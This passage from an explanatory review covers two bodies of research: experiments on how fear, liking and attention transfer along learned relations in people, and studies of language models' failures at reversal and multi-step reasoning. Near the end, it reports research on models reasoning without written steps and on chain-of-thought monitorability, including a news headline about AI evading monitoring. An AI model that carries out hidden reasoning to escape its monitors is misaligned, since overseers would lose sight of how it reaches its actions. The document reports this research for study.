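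The people who failed had still learned the order. All 17 in the first experiment passed tests on it, most with at most one mistake. The instructions were to press at whatever rate felt appropriate for each image, and nothing indicated that "more than" related to speed. Someone who pressed at the same rate for all five images could have understood the relation and seen no reason to apply it.

"Opposite" relations have given clearer results. In a 2007 experiment that Roche and colleagues describe, people learned that B1 and C1 were the same as A1, and that B2 and C2 were its opposite. Gruesome photographs then usually followed B1, and pleasant ones usually followed B2. All but one of the people who learned to press a key after B1 to avoid the photographs also pressed it for C1 and not for C2. People who had not been trained on the relations did not show this pattern. But C2 was both the opposite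 of B1 and the same as B2, since B2 and C2 were both opposites of A1. People might have not pressed the key for C2 for either reason, so the experiment does not show that being the opposite of something unpleasant is enough to make an item safe.

### Liking and values

Positive and negative opinions spread in a similar way. Grey and Barnes (1996), in *Stimulus equivalence and attitudes*, taught people three classes of three nonsense syllables, then showed them two videotapes, a sexual one labelled A1 and a religious one labelled A2. They then asked people to sort four more tapes as "good" or "bad" by their labels alone. Watters, Cummins and Roche (2023), in *How to Build and How not to Build an Implicit Measure*, explain that people sorted the tapes marked B1 and C1 in line with their opinion of A1, and those marked B2 and C2 in line with their opinion of A2.

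The opinions people formed through these links also depended on what else they could compare. When people watched a violent sexual video with a label from the third class, they found the ordinary sexual tapes more acceptable, and some called them good, even though the links between the labels had not changed.

Sorting tapes is an explicit judgement, and people could have reasoned that labels from the same group meant similar contents. That inference is a little less obvious in a taste test. In an experiment from 2000, people learned to link one nonsense syllable with "cancer" and "Brand X", and another with "holiday" and "Brand Y". They then rated a cola labelled Brand Y more highly than an identical cola labelled Brand X.

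Sandoz, Bordieri and colleagues (2021) recount the cola experiment in *An Examination of Transformation of Evaluative and Consequential Functions through Derived Relations* and extend the idea to personal values. They asked 34 students to write for ten minutes about what they valued most and then pick out words that stood for it, most often "family". The students also gave words for values that meant little to them but that they would be ashamed to admit not caring about, and for values they were indifferent to. A program chose three words for each student from these and a few filler words: a highly meaningful word, one that caused more difficulty than it had meaning, and a neutral word.

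For each word, students then learned to match an arbitrary shape to the word and to a second shape, which had no direct link to the word. On average, students rated the second shape for the meaningful word 14 out of 100 for meaningfulness before training and 85 afterwards. Of the 33 students who passed the test of derived links, 29 showed a substantial rise. The difficulty rating of the second shape for the difficult word rose from 23 to 53, though only 20 students showed a clear rise.

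The students could also press one key to enlarge an item, as if pulling it closer, and another to shrink it, as if pushing it away. Scores ran from −30 (always pushed away) to +30 (always pulled closer).

| Item | Meaningful word | Difficult word | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 25.8 | −19.2 | −18.8 |
| Shape matched to the word | 23.8 | −14.9 | −18.8 |
| Second shape, linked only through the first | 21.9 | −17.0 | −18.2 |

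The response weakened very little from the word to the second shape. But students pushed the neutral items away about as strongly as the difficult ones, even though they could leave an item alone. Many may have treated the task as a sorting exercise, pulling in whatever went with their value and pushing away the rest. If so, the scores are good evidence that students knew which shape went with which word, but weaker evidence that they had come to like one shape and dislike the others.

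Relations can also change what people will work for. *Empirical models of formative augmenting* reports an experiment in which people learned a "more than" ranking of possible rewards and then consistently made whichever response produced the higher-ranked one.

### Attention: "Yes but"

Ratings and key presses give people time to think, so Valdivia-Salas, Lombas and colleagues (2022) tested a faster response in *Derived generalization of attentional bias for laboratory-induced threat*. They studied attentional bias, the tendency to notice signs of danger quickly and have trouble looking away from them.

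A coloured rectangle flashed for a fifth of a second on the left or right of a screen. A small black square then appeared, usually on the same side, and the person pressed a key to say which side it was on. If the rectangle held their attention, they would be slow when the square appeared on the other side. The measure was therefore

attention score = time when the sides differ − time when they match.

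In a study by Valdivia-Salas and colleagues, a loud burst of noise followed one colour but never another. Among 86 students, the average score was 56 milliseconds for the colour paired with noise and 47 for the other. The difference was statistically significant but small, and only 56 students scored higher for the colour paired with noise. The researchers continued the analysis with only these students because the others had no bias that could transfer.

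The students had also learned to match each colour to a nonsense syllable and each syllable to a shape. Fifty-four of the 56 passed a test of the derived links between colours and shapes. But as a group, these 54 showed no reliable attentional bias toward the shape linked to the colour paired with the noise. The bias appeared only in the 14 who also expected the noise more after that shape than after the other one. Their average scores were 54 milliseconds for the shape linked to the noise and 37 for the other.

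So attentional bias can spread along a derived relation, but it did so only in the 14 people who had come to expect the noise. This conclusion is tentative, because Valdivia-Salas and colleagues selected those 14 after finding no effect in the whole group. They also tried selecting people who found the first shape more arousing, more threatening or more unpleasant, and none of those selections produced a significant result.

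They suggest two reasons why so few people expected the noise. Everyone had first practised the task with both shapes in silence, which may have taught them that the shapes were harmless. The matching task and the attention task also looked so different that people may not have connected what they learned in one with the other.

The layout of training may also have played a part. The links ran from colour to syllable to shape, so getting from the shape to the colour that had signalled the noise took two backward steps. In "Safe From Harm", the path from green back to Zid and on to blue had only one backward step, and people had three seconds to take it. In the attention task, the black square appeared about a fifth of a second after the shape, leaving almost no time to work out the connection.

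### What transfer depends on

Transfer depends first on whether the person has formed the class. Vervoort and colleagues sent home the 16 students who did not complete the matching task in time, and Dymond and colleagues repeated the training until people passed. The high rates of transfer in these experiments therefore apply to people who had learned the links, and the rates among everyone who started would probably be lower. People can also pass the test without showing transfer, as in the attention experiment. *Extinction of transferred avoidance functions* cites a possible reason from Fields and colleagues, who argued in 1993 that people can pass tests of derived links even when some members of a class are more closely related than others.

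The order of training matters because a class may never form if its items already have meanings that conflict with the new links. Watters and colleagues describe an experiment in which Watt and colleagues tried to create classes that joined Catholic names with Protestant symbols and Protestant names with Catholic symbols. The classes formed reliably in people from England but not in people from Northern Ireland, who had grown up learning that such names and symbols did not go together.

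Meanings that people acquire in the laboratory can also interfere with forming new classes. Roche and Barnes paired some nonsense words with sexual film clips and others with non-sexual ones, then tried to teach classes that cut across the two groups. People who had learned the first grouping well kept to it in the later test, while those who had not learned it formed the new classes more easily.

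People with a greater fear of snakes have more trouble forming classes of snake pictures than classes of flower pictures. The obstacle seems to be having to separate things that already go together, rather than strong emotion. Tyndall and colleagues found that people were slowest to form two classes when they had learned to give the same positive response to all six items, and fastest when the classes matched a difference they had already learned between the items.

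The experiments also differ in whether people learned the links before or after the danger. Dougher and colleagues (1994), Dymond and colleagues, and Vervoort and colleagues all taught the classes first. Valdivia-Salas and colleagues introduced the noise before teaching the links, and did not test the derived links until after the attention task. Their students may not have thought about how the colours and shapes were related until that last test. In "Safe From Harm", people had already matched blue with green several times before the shocks began. Some people show transfer before any test of the derived links, so the test cannot be essential, but it may well help. No experiment described here varied only the order.

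Context affects which responses transfer, even when the relation is clear. In the key-pressing experiment by Munnelly and colleagues, people knew the order of the images, but many pressed as if it were irrelevant, and one pressed in the reverse order. This fits relational frame theory's distinction between cues for relations and cues for functions.

People differ a great deal in whether they show transfer, and some of the variation seems to depend on the kind of response. Nearly everyone transferred a deliberate judgement about a shape's meaning, about three quarters transferred a change in skin conductance in the 1994 experiment, and only about a quarter of those eligible showed the full pattern in the attention experiment. The comparison is rough because the procedures differed, but it suggests that a response spreads more easily when the person has time to think about the relation. Valdivia-Salas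 and colleagues recommend studying whether traits such as anxiety or intelligence, which their own experiment did not measure, explain who shows transfer.

### Small samples and guessing the purpose

Vervoort and colleagues criticise the 1994 work for testing only eight people per experiment and using no statistical tests. This is less of a concern for fear that spreads along sameness relations, because they replicated that effect themselves and cite another successful replication by Valverde and colleagues. The evidence that people fear a "more than" item more than the original is weaker. It comes mainly from six of eight people in 2007, and later, stricter experiments measured only key pressing and had mixed results.

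A harder objection is that participants may guess what the experimenter wants. Someone who spends half an hour matching figures and then receives shocks after one of them will probably suspect that the tasks are connected. Vervoort and colleagues even told their students that what they learned in the first part might be important later.

Control groups that skipped the training in relations only partly answer this. They show that the links are necessary, but people who never learned the links also had no hint about which response to give. Skin conductance is better evidence, because people cannot easily raise it on request for only one figure. The attention experiment also counts against the idea that participants simply do what they think is expected. Almost all of its students knew which shape went with the noisy colour, yet most did not report expecting the noise.

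Guessing may also be part of how transfer works. Dymond and colleagues discuss the view that people avoid things because of beliefs about what will happen, which they can form from experience, instruction or inference. On that view, if a person sees green, remembers that it goes with blue and concludes that a shock is coming, that inference produces the fear and doesn't undermine the experiment. It would be a problem if the person expected no shock and pressed the key only to be helpful. Deducting money for each key press, for example, would help to separate the two cases, because a person who expected no shock would then have a reason not to press.

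## Symmetry: learning "A is B" and answering "B is A"

A language model that has learned in training that A is B often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They used invented celebrities so the models could not have seen the facts before.

GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Berglund and colleagues sorted them into three groups of 30 facts and reworded each fact 30 times. In one group the name always came before the description, and in another the description always came first. The third group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that such facts can be stated in either order. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on all three groups, they asked it about the facts it had seen in only one order.

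| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

A model that scores zero could still have a weak tendency toward the right answer, so Berglund and colleagues also checked the probability the model gave to the correct name, given the description. This probability was no higher than that of a random name from the training set. They tried other model sizes, another model family (Llama), other training settings and a much larger dataset, and none of these helped. The same models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

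In another experiment, closer to the training of dispositions, they trained Llama models on instructions about how to answer certain questions. The models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when the instructions had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", but less than 7% of the time, probably no better than chance, when the form was "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". The instructions affected what the models did only if the question came before the answer, which is the order in which the models later needed them.

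Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect using facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed when asked who her son is. This is weaker evidence than the results with invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained. People would also find the second question harder, since the parents are mostly obscure.

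### Why next-token training works in one direction

A model learns the sentence about Daphne Barrington from left to right, so training raises the probability of the description given the name. Training also raises the probability of the name, but nothing comes before the name, so the model learns only that a sentence can begin with "Daphne". The reversed question requires the model to produce the name after reading the description, which it never had to do in training.

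In probability theory the two directions are connected by Bayes' rule:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

If a learner's probabilities are consistent, raising P(B | A) also raises P(A | B), unless P(A) or P(B) changes to compensate. But a language model computes each probability afresh from its weights, and next-token training does nothing to make them consistent.

If this is the cause, training the same model differently should remove the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GLM, a family of models that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks. When a model fills in a blank, it can see the text on both sides, so it sometimes has to work out a missing name from the description after it. Lv and colleagues trained two GLM models on facts with the name first, then asked for the name. With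 next-token training, both models scored 0%. With blank-filling, the smaller one scored 88% and the larger one 74%. Lv and colleagues also adapted blank-filling to Llama, which raised its score from 0% to about 70%.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, show what happens to the weights in a very small model. It has a single layer and answers questions such as "The husband of Alice is?". Its knowledge is in one matrix, with a column for each word that can appear in a question and a row for each possible answer. To score an answer, the model averages two weights from that answer's row, one from the person's column and one from the column for the relation. The part of the matrix that links people to people has four blocks:

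| | Question mentions a wife | Question mentions a husband |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is a wife** | The name of Alice is Alice | The wife of Bob is Alice |
| **Answer is a husband** | The husband of Alice is Bob | The name of Bob is Bob |

Training only on sentences like "The husband of Alice is Bob" fills in the lower-left block, giving each correct pair a high weight. The upper-right block, which the model needs to answer the reversed question, stays empty. Ma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model trained this way gives every wife the same score when asked who Bob's wife is, so it can only guess.

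### The Identity Bridge

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to add statements that link each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They call these statements an identity bridge. The statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but Ma and colleagues prove that adding them makes the one-layer model give the correct wife the highest score.

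The reason lies in which solution the training procedure prefers. Many different matrices fit the training sentences equally well. In this model, training tends toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that also favours matrices whose columns resemble each other. A single couple is enough to illustrate the effect. Let the weight from Alice to Bob be 1, and let x, between 0 and 1, be the untrained weight from Bob to Alice. Without the identity statements, the other two weights are 0 and

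nuclear norm = 1 + x,

which is smallest when x = 0, so the reverse link stays empty. If the identity statements set the other two weights to 1, then

nuclear norm = √(5 − 2x + x²).

This is 2.24 when x = 0 and 2.06 when x = 0.5. The simplest matrix that fits the data therefore includes a link from Bob to Alice, although no training sentence required one. That link must be weaker than the one from Bob to himself, or the model would get Bob's own name wrong.

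The theorem's most important assumption is that the model represents "wife of" as the exact negative of "husband of". This builds in the fact that the two relations are inverses, so the model has to learn only which people they connect. Ma and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining gives models something close to this representation, which is plausible for husbands and wives but less so for relations that people seldom state both ways.

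The simple version of the remedy failed in a real model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 invented couples, and adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did not teach it to reverse the relation for any of them. They had to replace that statement with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and add "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of "The name of Alice's husband is Bob". With this mixture, accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" rose from near zero to about 50%, and accuracy on parents and children rose by about as much.

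The rewritten version is a less direct test of symmetry than the original. In training, the model learns to answer "Alice" when asked for the wife of "Alice's husband". It also learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name. It then answers "Alice" when asked for Bob's wife, so the trained response has spread from one description of a person to another (a later section explains the theory behind this).

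A shortcut limits the gains. The sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" can also teach the model to repeat whichever name follows "wife of", so that it completes "The wife of Bob is" with "Bob". Within a few training steps, the model copied the name nearly 100% of the time. The rate fell to about 10% over the first 200 steps and then slowly rose again. With the simple identity statements, it ended at around 60%.

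Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, about 50% for ordinary two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero and so favours simpler matrices, also affected accuracy, which was 12% at the weakest setting Ma and colleagues tried, 55% at the best and 33% at the strongest. They used the best setting in their main experiments, so the 50% figure is for the method after some tuning.

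The remedy resembles the identity training that produced symmetry in some pigeons, perhaps by linking an item's two roles. The identity statements similarly connect a person's column in the matrix (the name in the question) to that person's row (the name as an answer). But nobody has shown that the two methods work in the same way, and plain identity statements, the closest match to what the pigeons learned, did not improve reversal in the real language model.

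### Whether examples of reversal teach the skill

Researchers can use language models to test the relational frame theorists' idea that learners come to derive relations through exposure to many examples. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) gave models far more practice than any sea lion has had.

Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a model from scratch on a dataset that Lampinen and colleagues had created in 2025. The dataset has 1,000 made-up items and 20 relations, each with an inverse, which makes 20,000 facts. Writing each fact in both directions gives 40,000 short sequences. The training data left out only the reversed form of 200 facts, so it included 99% of the facts in both directions. With ordinary next-token training, the model still scored near 0% on the 200 missing reversals.

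Coda-Forno and colleagues got the same result with a pretrained model, Gemma 3. They fine-tuned it on invented comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and included the reverse of 40% of them in the training data. The model could not reverse the rest. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also found that a model scored 0% after training on every forward pair and half of the reversed ones.

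However, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that next-token models can sometimes learn to reverse facts from examples. They trained models on facts about one set of entities in both directions and facts about another set in only one direction, then tested the missing directions. When each entity was a single symbol with its own representation, the models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 out of 1 on the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct answer's place in the model's list of guesses. When the entities had two-token names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0.0%.

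Wang and Sun propose two reasons why names make reversal difficult. One is that the model may represent a person differently when reading the name than when about to produce it, so what it learns about one representation does not carry over to the other. The other is that names overlap, so training on one John Smith also changes the model's representation of everyone else called John or Smith. In support, they built a model that predicts internal representations instead of words, and it learned to reverse facts about named entities. It did worse when more entities shared a first name or surname, and better when they added a component that kept the names apart. This design depends on knowing in advance where each name ends in the text, so it is not yet a practical remedy.

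Name length cannot explain the whole difference, because the items in Coda-Forno and colleagues' 40,000 sequences were also single tokens. The difference may lie in the training. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps, reported the best test score from any point in training, and did not add random extra tokens to their sequences, whereas Coda-Forno and colleagues did. No experiment has yet shown which of these matters.

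These experiments are evidence against the idea that enough examples will teach reversal to any learner. Whether examples help seems to depend on how the learner represents the items. The experiments do not refute the relational frame theorists' account of children, because children may well represent a ball as the same thing whether they are hearing its name or looking for it.

### Masked training and separate storage

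Coda-Forno and colleagues then tried masked training, in which the model has to restore hidden words. In one version, a model that can use the words on both sides of a blank fills it in directly. In the other, an ordinary next-token model reads a copy of the sentence with some words hidden and then writes out the complete sentence. The researchers also ran each version without ever hiding A, the source of the fact, so the model never had to restore it.

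| Test facts | Next-token training | Filling in blanks | Writing out the full sentence | Either masked version, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 missing reversals | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Invented comparisons | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

As the last column shows, masked training worked only if the model sometimes had to produce A from the rest of the sentence, including B. Bidirectional attention alone was not enough. For the model that filled in blanks directly, hiding only A did not work reliably, but hiding both A and B at various times worked consistently.

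Coda-Forno and colleagues found the same limit in the forward direction. They trained a blank-filling model on A → B without ever hiding B. The model used B at every step to predict the other words, but it scored 0% when asked to complete A → B. They point out that developers often train chatbots to predict only the answers in a conversation, not the questions. A name that appears only in the questions may therefore affect the model's responses without the model being able to readily produce it. For the medicine with three names, a model trained on questions about Brelvane might learn to give the alcohol warning and still be unable to produce the name "Brelvane" when asked about ostrimidol.

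By the standard of the matching task, most of this success does not count as derived symmetry, because masked training rewards something very close to the reversed link. The model must still handle a change of form, since it was trained to restore A at the start of "A is more dangerous than B", while the test question begins with B and uses the inverse relation. It is also sensitive to the relation's direction. When Coda-Forno and colleagues put B in A's place but left the relation unchanged, which made A the wrong answer, the models never answered A.

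The researchers also looked for signs that a model stores a fact and its reverse as one piece of knowledge, by comparing its internal states just before it answered the forward and reversed questions. The states should differ somewhat because the model is about to produce different names. But if both answers drew on a single stored fact, the states should be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts. In the blank-filling model, they were not noticeably closer. In the other model, the states for facts with the same source were closer to each other than the states for a fact and its reverse were.

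Coda-Forno and colleagues then tested for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse, even if the two were far apart. They trained a classifier to distinguish that step from the step between two different facts. It could not tell a reversal from a step to an unrelated fact in the model that wrote full sentences, or from a step to another fact about the same source in the blank-filling model. The models seem to store the two directions as separate facts. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a nonlinear connection between the two directions remains possible.

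Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied diffusion language models, which write by filling in blanks in any order. In a one-layer version, the score that B gives to A as the missing word is

attention paid to B × weight from B to A.

Training a diffusion model to restore A in "[blank] is B" strengthens the weight from B to A, and the model can use the same weight to complete "B is [blank]". Only the attention depends on where B is in the sentence. When Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on facts stated in only one order, the diffusion models answered between 34% and 56% of reversed questions correctly, and the next-token models answered none. With a position encoding that disturbs the attention less, the diffusion models answered more than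 99% correctly.

The two findings are compatible. Jeon and colleagues show that two questions with the answer A can share a weight. The question with the answer B depends on a different weight, from A to B, so even their model stores the two directions of a fact separately. It learns both because training sometimes hides A and sometimes B.

Larger diffusion models still have a reversal problem, though a weaker one than next-token models. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned one, LLaDA, on facts about parents and children stated in a single order. The probability of the correct reversed answer rose steadily but stayed below that of the forward answer. *DiffER* (2026) reports that performance collapses on direct reversal questions, and attributes this partly to names being split into several tokens and partly to training data that gives most facts in one order. *Factual Access States in Diffusion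 Language Models* (2026) reports that editing a fact in such a model can take effect in one direction but not the other.

### Training on reversed text

Golovneva and colleagues used a more direct remedy, mixing a reversed copy of each training document in with the originals. The model still processed text from left to right, but B came before A in the reversed copies, so it had to predict A from B.

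The results of training on reversed text depend on which words stay in their original order. If the order of all the words is reversed, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", and the model learns to produce the name backwards. In a test with made-up names, this method scored 95.8% when the names had two words, 16.9% when they had three and 2.0% when they had five. Keeping each name in its normal order raised all three scores to 100%. Cutting the text into random chunks and reversing the order of the chunks worked equally well, as long as the chunks could be as long as the names.

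On the invented celebrities, reversing text in random chunks raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy at naming a person from a description from 0% to 99% when the training text gave the name first. When the training text gave the description first, accuracy at giving the description from the name rose from 4% to 70%. The effect was smaller when Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with reversed text. Given the name of a celebrity's parent and ten attempts, the model named the celebrity 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained with the same amount of computation but no reversed text. Reversed text lowered general ability slightly, with an average score on standard tests of 47.6, compared with 49.4 without it.

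Training on reversed text also teaches a model only the predictions that the text contains. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of which began with the person's name. They also trained the models on reversed copies, in which the name came after all six of the person's details. The models could then name the person from all six details about 99% of the time, but their accuracy was near zero when they were given only the date of birth, even if nobody else shared it.

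All the remedies that reach high accuracy on ordinary names in some way train the model to produce A from B. A developer who wants a model to connect a medicine's names in both directions can write some of the training sentences in each order. This is easy for a few hundred facts but much harder for a whole pretraining corpus. It also doesn't help with other kinds of inference. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) calls the existing training fixes for reversal and for combining relations specialized because each addresses only one kind of failure.

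### Recognizing a fact without being able to produce it

A model that cannot produce a reversed answer can sometimes pick it out of a list. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and then asked for each person's name, either as an open question or as a multiple-choice question with four names, where guessing would score 25%.

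| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The top row is what one would expect if the models recalled the description for each name on the list, since they had learned to go from name to description. The bottom row is stranger, because these models could name the person without a list but did about as well as chance when choosing from a list that included the right name.

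Lin and colleagues attribute the results in both rows to the models' habit of starting from names. When asked to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a name from the question or the list, even after training in which the description had always come first. One model, for instance, had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed an underwater symphony. But because Xavier Pendleton's name was among the options, it wrote that he was the composer and chose him. The list led the model to start from a name instead of using the direction in which it knew the answer.

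Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar difference between producing and recognizing answers in much stronger models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a question as direct if it followed the article's order and reversed if it did not. Among the facts it had evidently learned, GPT-5 got 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones right when it answered without thinking first. All but one of the models did worse on reversed questions. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the models did better on them.

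GPT-5's nine-point gap on Wikipedia facts and the near-zero scores on invented facts measure different things. Facts on Wikipedia usually appear elsewhere too, often in the other order, so GPT-5's training data probably contained many of them in both orders. The near-zero scores are a better guide to facts that a model has been trained on in only one order, such as a new product name in a fine-tuning set.

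Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models connect the two items in both directions and only have trouble recalling the answer. Their multiple-choice results do not establish this, because a model can also pass such a test by checking each option in the forward direction. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that models do something like this when the options are names.

Thinking before answering raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from nine points to two. Calderon and colleagues believe thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored, since it helped far less with facts the model had not learned. It may also let the model list its own candidates and check each one in the forward direction. That would give the right answer without any stored link from B to A, but only if the model listed the correct name.

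## Transitivity: joining relations that were learned separately

Language models often have trouble with transitivity, even when they were trained from A to B and from B to C. The reversal curse gives no reason to expect this, because getting from A to C then takes no backward step. How much trouble models have depends on the kind of relation, and researchers have used three kinds of task to study it.

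| Task | What the model learns | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining facts | Russ is married to Hay; Hay was born in Showing | Where was Russ's spouse born? |
| Ordering | A ranks above B; B ranks above C | Does A rank above C? |
| Equivalence | A goes with B; B goes with C | Does A go with C, C with A, and each item with itself? |

Chaining is not transitivity in the strict sense, because it joins two different relations, marriage and birthplace. It is an instance of combinatorial entailment.

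### Chaining two new facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested chaining on 693 made-up pairs of facts about fictional characters, like those about Russ and Hay. They fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) on questions about the individual facts, each in 30 wordings, with the two facts in a pair always in separate documents. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", sometimes with the steps written out and sometimes with only the city as the answer. They then tested the models on the combined question for the other 243 pairs.

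The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They could answer the combined question when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Llama and Qwen gave the right city about the same probability as a city from another character's answer. Training on 450 combined questions had not taught the models to combine facts about characters who weren't in those questions.

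Where the model stores each fact may explain part of the failure, but not all of it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. To answer in a single pass, it has to recall Hay in a lower layer and then use Hay to recall Showing in a higher one. If the birthplace is stored in a lower layer than the marriage, the model recalls Hay too late to use it. But if this were the only problem, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models would score around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained a copy of Llama in stages, so that training on the marriages changed only the lower layers and training on the birthplaces changed only the layers above them. It still scored close to chance. Adding a training signal that pushed Llama to represent Hay internally partway through the question didn't help either. Llama learned to do this for its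 training questions but not for new ones.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model fails because Hay is the answer in one fact and the cue in the other. From the first fact, the model learns a representation of Hay that makes it write "Hay". From the second, it learns to recall Showing after reading "Hay". Nothing in training makes the representation used for writing "Hay" match the one used for reading it, so the second step may be unable to use the result of the first. Writing the steps out solves this because the model then reads its own "Hay" as ordinary text. Urcuioli's explanation of why pigeons fail at transitivity has the same form.

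### A familiar middle item

The same models did better when the two facts were in one training document. But a document that mentions Russ and then Showing also trains the model to predict Showing directly from Russ, so the model may have learned that direct link instead of combining the two facts. Llama also scored above zero without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated pairs.

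A better test of combining used one new fact and one the model already knew. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama, for example, that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. They did this with 17 sets of new facts, on subjects such as languages and countries. Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. If it had combined them whenever it had both, it would have scored about

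0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 64%.

The model scored about 20%, less than a third of what was possible. This is still good evidence that it can combine separately learned facts without writing out intermediate steps, because no training document could have linked a fictional woman to Scala's creator.

It is unclear why a familiar fact makes such a difference. Pretraining text mentions Scala many times, both as the answer to a question and as the subject of a sentence, so the model may have already connected its two roles, while Hay appeared in only two facts. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment also covered only one order, with the new fact first and the familiar one second.

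These results make the favourable version of the medicine example look less favourable. Going from Brelvane to a warning attached to KT-4471 needs no reversals, but every link is new and the middle names are unfamiliar. A model that answers without writing out its steps may well fail. It might do better if the chemical name were a common one, such as ibuprofen. (A later section covers experiments in which models did act on a description they reached through another name.)

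### Unwritten steps in frontier models

Stronger models are fairly good at combining facts they already know. This is hard to test because a model may have seen the first and last items together in training. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it may answer "United States" only because that country often appears near the actor's name. Yang, Kassner and colleagues dealt with this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by leaving out questions whose two ends might have appeared together in training.

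*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on combinations of facts that hardly anyone would write down. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
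|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four steps. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no useful information but give the model more tokens to process before it answers. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two steps and 18% on three.

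Gemini's scores are slightly uncertain because users cannot switch off its written reasoning. Greenblatt discouraged it in the prompts and marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden. The scores also depend on the choice of facts. On better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose to 52% while Gemini's fell to 53%. The improvement since GPT-4 is still large, and Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, calls Greenblatt's posts a notable update on earlier work.

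Newer models have probably improved further. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes. Maths problems test calculation more than recall of linked facts, but both require a model to carry an intermediate result forward without writing it down.

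Some of this progress comes from better pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture help too. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers more than once. In principle this should help with chaining, because a model that finds Hay too late on one pass could still look up the birthplace on the next.

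Smaller models can still fail to combine facts that they recall reliably. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tested open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions about dates, such as which of two events came first. They counted a failure only if the model had shown reliable recall of every fact involved, by answering consistently across several wordings and getting each part of the question right on its own. With two facts, Qwen3-8B never failed, Qwen2.5-7B failed 12% of the time and DeepHermes-3 failed 47% of the time, although the three were about equally reliable on single facts. Each of these figures comes from 25 questions or fewer. With six facts, every model failed at least two thirds of the time.

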